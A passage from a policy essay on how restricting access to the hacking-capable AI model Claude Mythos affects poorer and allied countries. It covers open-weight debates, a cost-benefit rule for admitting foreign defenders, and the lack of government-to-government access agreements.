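The countries discussed so far have large banks, security agencies and ministers who can call Washington. Many others have none of these. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists the 14 countries that the Financial Times named in Anthropic's June expansion. The list was incomplete, but India was the only country on it that was not rich, and none was in Africa or Latin America.

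Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can make excluded countries worse off without making anyone safer. The paper is mainly about limits on open weights. Gomes notes that only 39 countries host large public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have centres with the chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters, and China about 15%. A country without AI chips can't train a leading model, but it can run a small open-weight one on ordinary servers.

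If rich countries take that option away and offer nothing in its place, Gomes expects people to use unapproved tools in secret, governments to depend more on foreign clouds, and some users to move to suppliers outside Western rules. The paradox in the title is that the activity continues, but where fewer people can see it.

The evidence for this displacement is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. The first case concerns hardware and the second office rules, so neither shows what happens when a developer withholds weights. A clerk who secretly uses a chatbot has many to choose from, but someone who wants a model as capable as Mythos may have to wait months for one.

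Gomes argues that cheaper AI won't close the gap by itself, because training still needs enormous clusters, and a country that pays for cheap access to a foreign model still sends its data abroad and can't shape the model. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, which also makes misuse cheaper.

The claim about inequality doesn't depend on the one about displacement, and I find it more convincing. Even if a restriction worked perfectly, a hospital in a poor country would bear some of the burden and have no say in the decision. But the same hospital may be the easiest target for anyone who downloads a powerful hacking model. If the weights were published, a ransomware gang could use them immediately, while the hospital may lack the staff to use them. Fairness is therefore a stronger argument for hosted access and free repairs than for open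 weights when a model can hack, though it favours publishing a model that translates medical advice.

Gomes accepts that restriction does less damage when it comes with "governed alternatives", such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access, but would prefer to publish weights widely and put the controls in the chips. Special hardware would record large training runs, tie the most powerful models to approved machines, and lose some of its abilities if it failed to check in. Regional bodies such as the African Union would help run the checks, so that rich countries did not control them alone.

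This would take years, because most existing chips lack the necessary hardware and Nvidia and its manufacturer would have to cooperate. It could also recreate the original problem, because a country whose chips slow down when they miss a check-in would depend on whoever issues the approval, much as Anthropic's foreign customers depended on the Commerce Department.

### Weighing a defender against an attacker

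People who favour restriction can accept that most of these harms are real and still think them smaller than the harm of arming an attacker. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile group real advantages against fragile financial systems if its safeguards failed. Not everyone without access wanted the model opened up, either. Germany's central bank called for European access, but FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, warned that uncontrolled, broad availability of such models would be a "systemic risk".

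The disagreement is partly about whose losses count. Let B be the damage that a foreign organisation would prevent each year with the model, and s the share of that damage that would otherwise fall on the country imposing the restriction. Let p be the yearly chance that access reaches an attacker through that organisation, and H the extra harm the attacker would then do. To be cautious, assume that all of H falls on the restricting country. Then:

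admit the organisation on national grounds if s × B > p × H

admit it on global grounds if B > p × H

In a hypothetical case, access to a model would let a foreign bank prevent $100 million of damage, $10 million of it in the United States, but a leak would let an attacker cause $5 billion. If the chance of a leak is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $5 million, and even a purely self-interested American government should admit the bank. If the chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $50 million, and that government would refuse, although the world as a whole would be better off if it agreed. Better vetting can therefore do more for foreign defenders than appeals to fairness, because it lowers the chance of a leak.

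### Access by agreement

Governments can also restrict a model generally and give their allies access by agreement, but so far there are few real agreements.

Most foreign access to Mythos, including ENISA's, depends on arrangements between Anthropic and individual organisations, and the US government can object to them. ENISA's arrangement is voluntary, but The Next Web notes that the EU's AI Act had given the Commission stronger powers over such models in August, and that the Commission has not said whether pressure played a part.

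Agreements between governments mostly cover matters other than access to models. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on AI supply chains and critical minerals, while the order still blocked their access to Mythos. The EU and the United States have promised to pursue mutual recognition of their cybersecurity rules, but that would not by itself give anyone access to a model.

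The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at its June summit, where the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a US-led coalition with common safety standards and structured access to advanced models. The German Marshall Fund, which describes the meeting, finds that allies still have no shared framework. It considers the existing international export control groups too slow, because their many members decide by consensus, and suggests a transatlantic working group that could settle disputes before they become crises. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, similarly told Axios that partners should help set the standards instead of having them imposed.

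A useful agreement would have to set terms for ending access as well as granting it. An agency halfway through scanning a country's payment system needs notice before it loses the model, a stated reason, and a way to finish urgent repairs. The June order gave Anthropic's foreign partners none of these.

The United States has its own reason to offer such terms. It needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to enforce its limits on China, because they control important parts of the chip supply chain. The German Marshall Fund argues that no credible export control regime for advanced AI can work without them. The United States could lose their cooperation if it keeps treating them as a risk.
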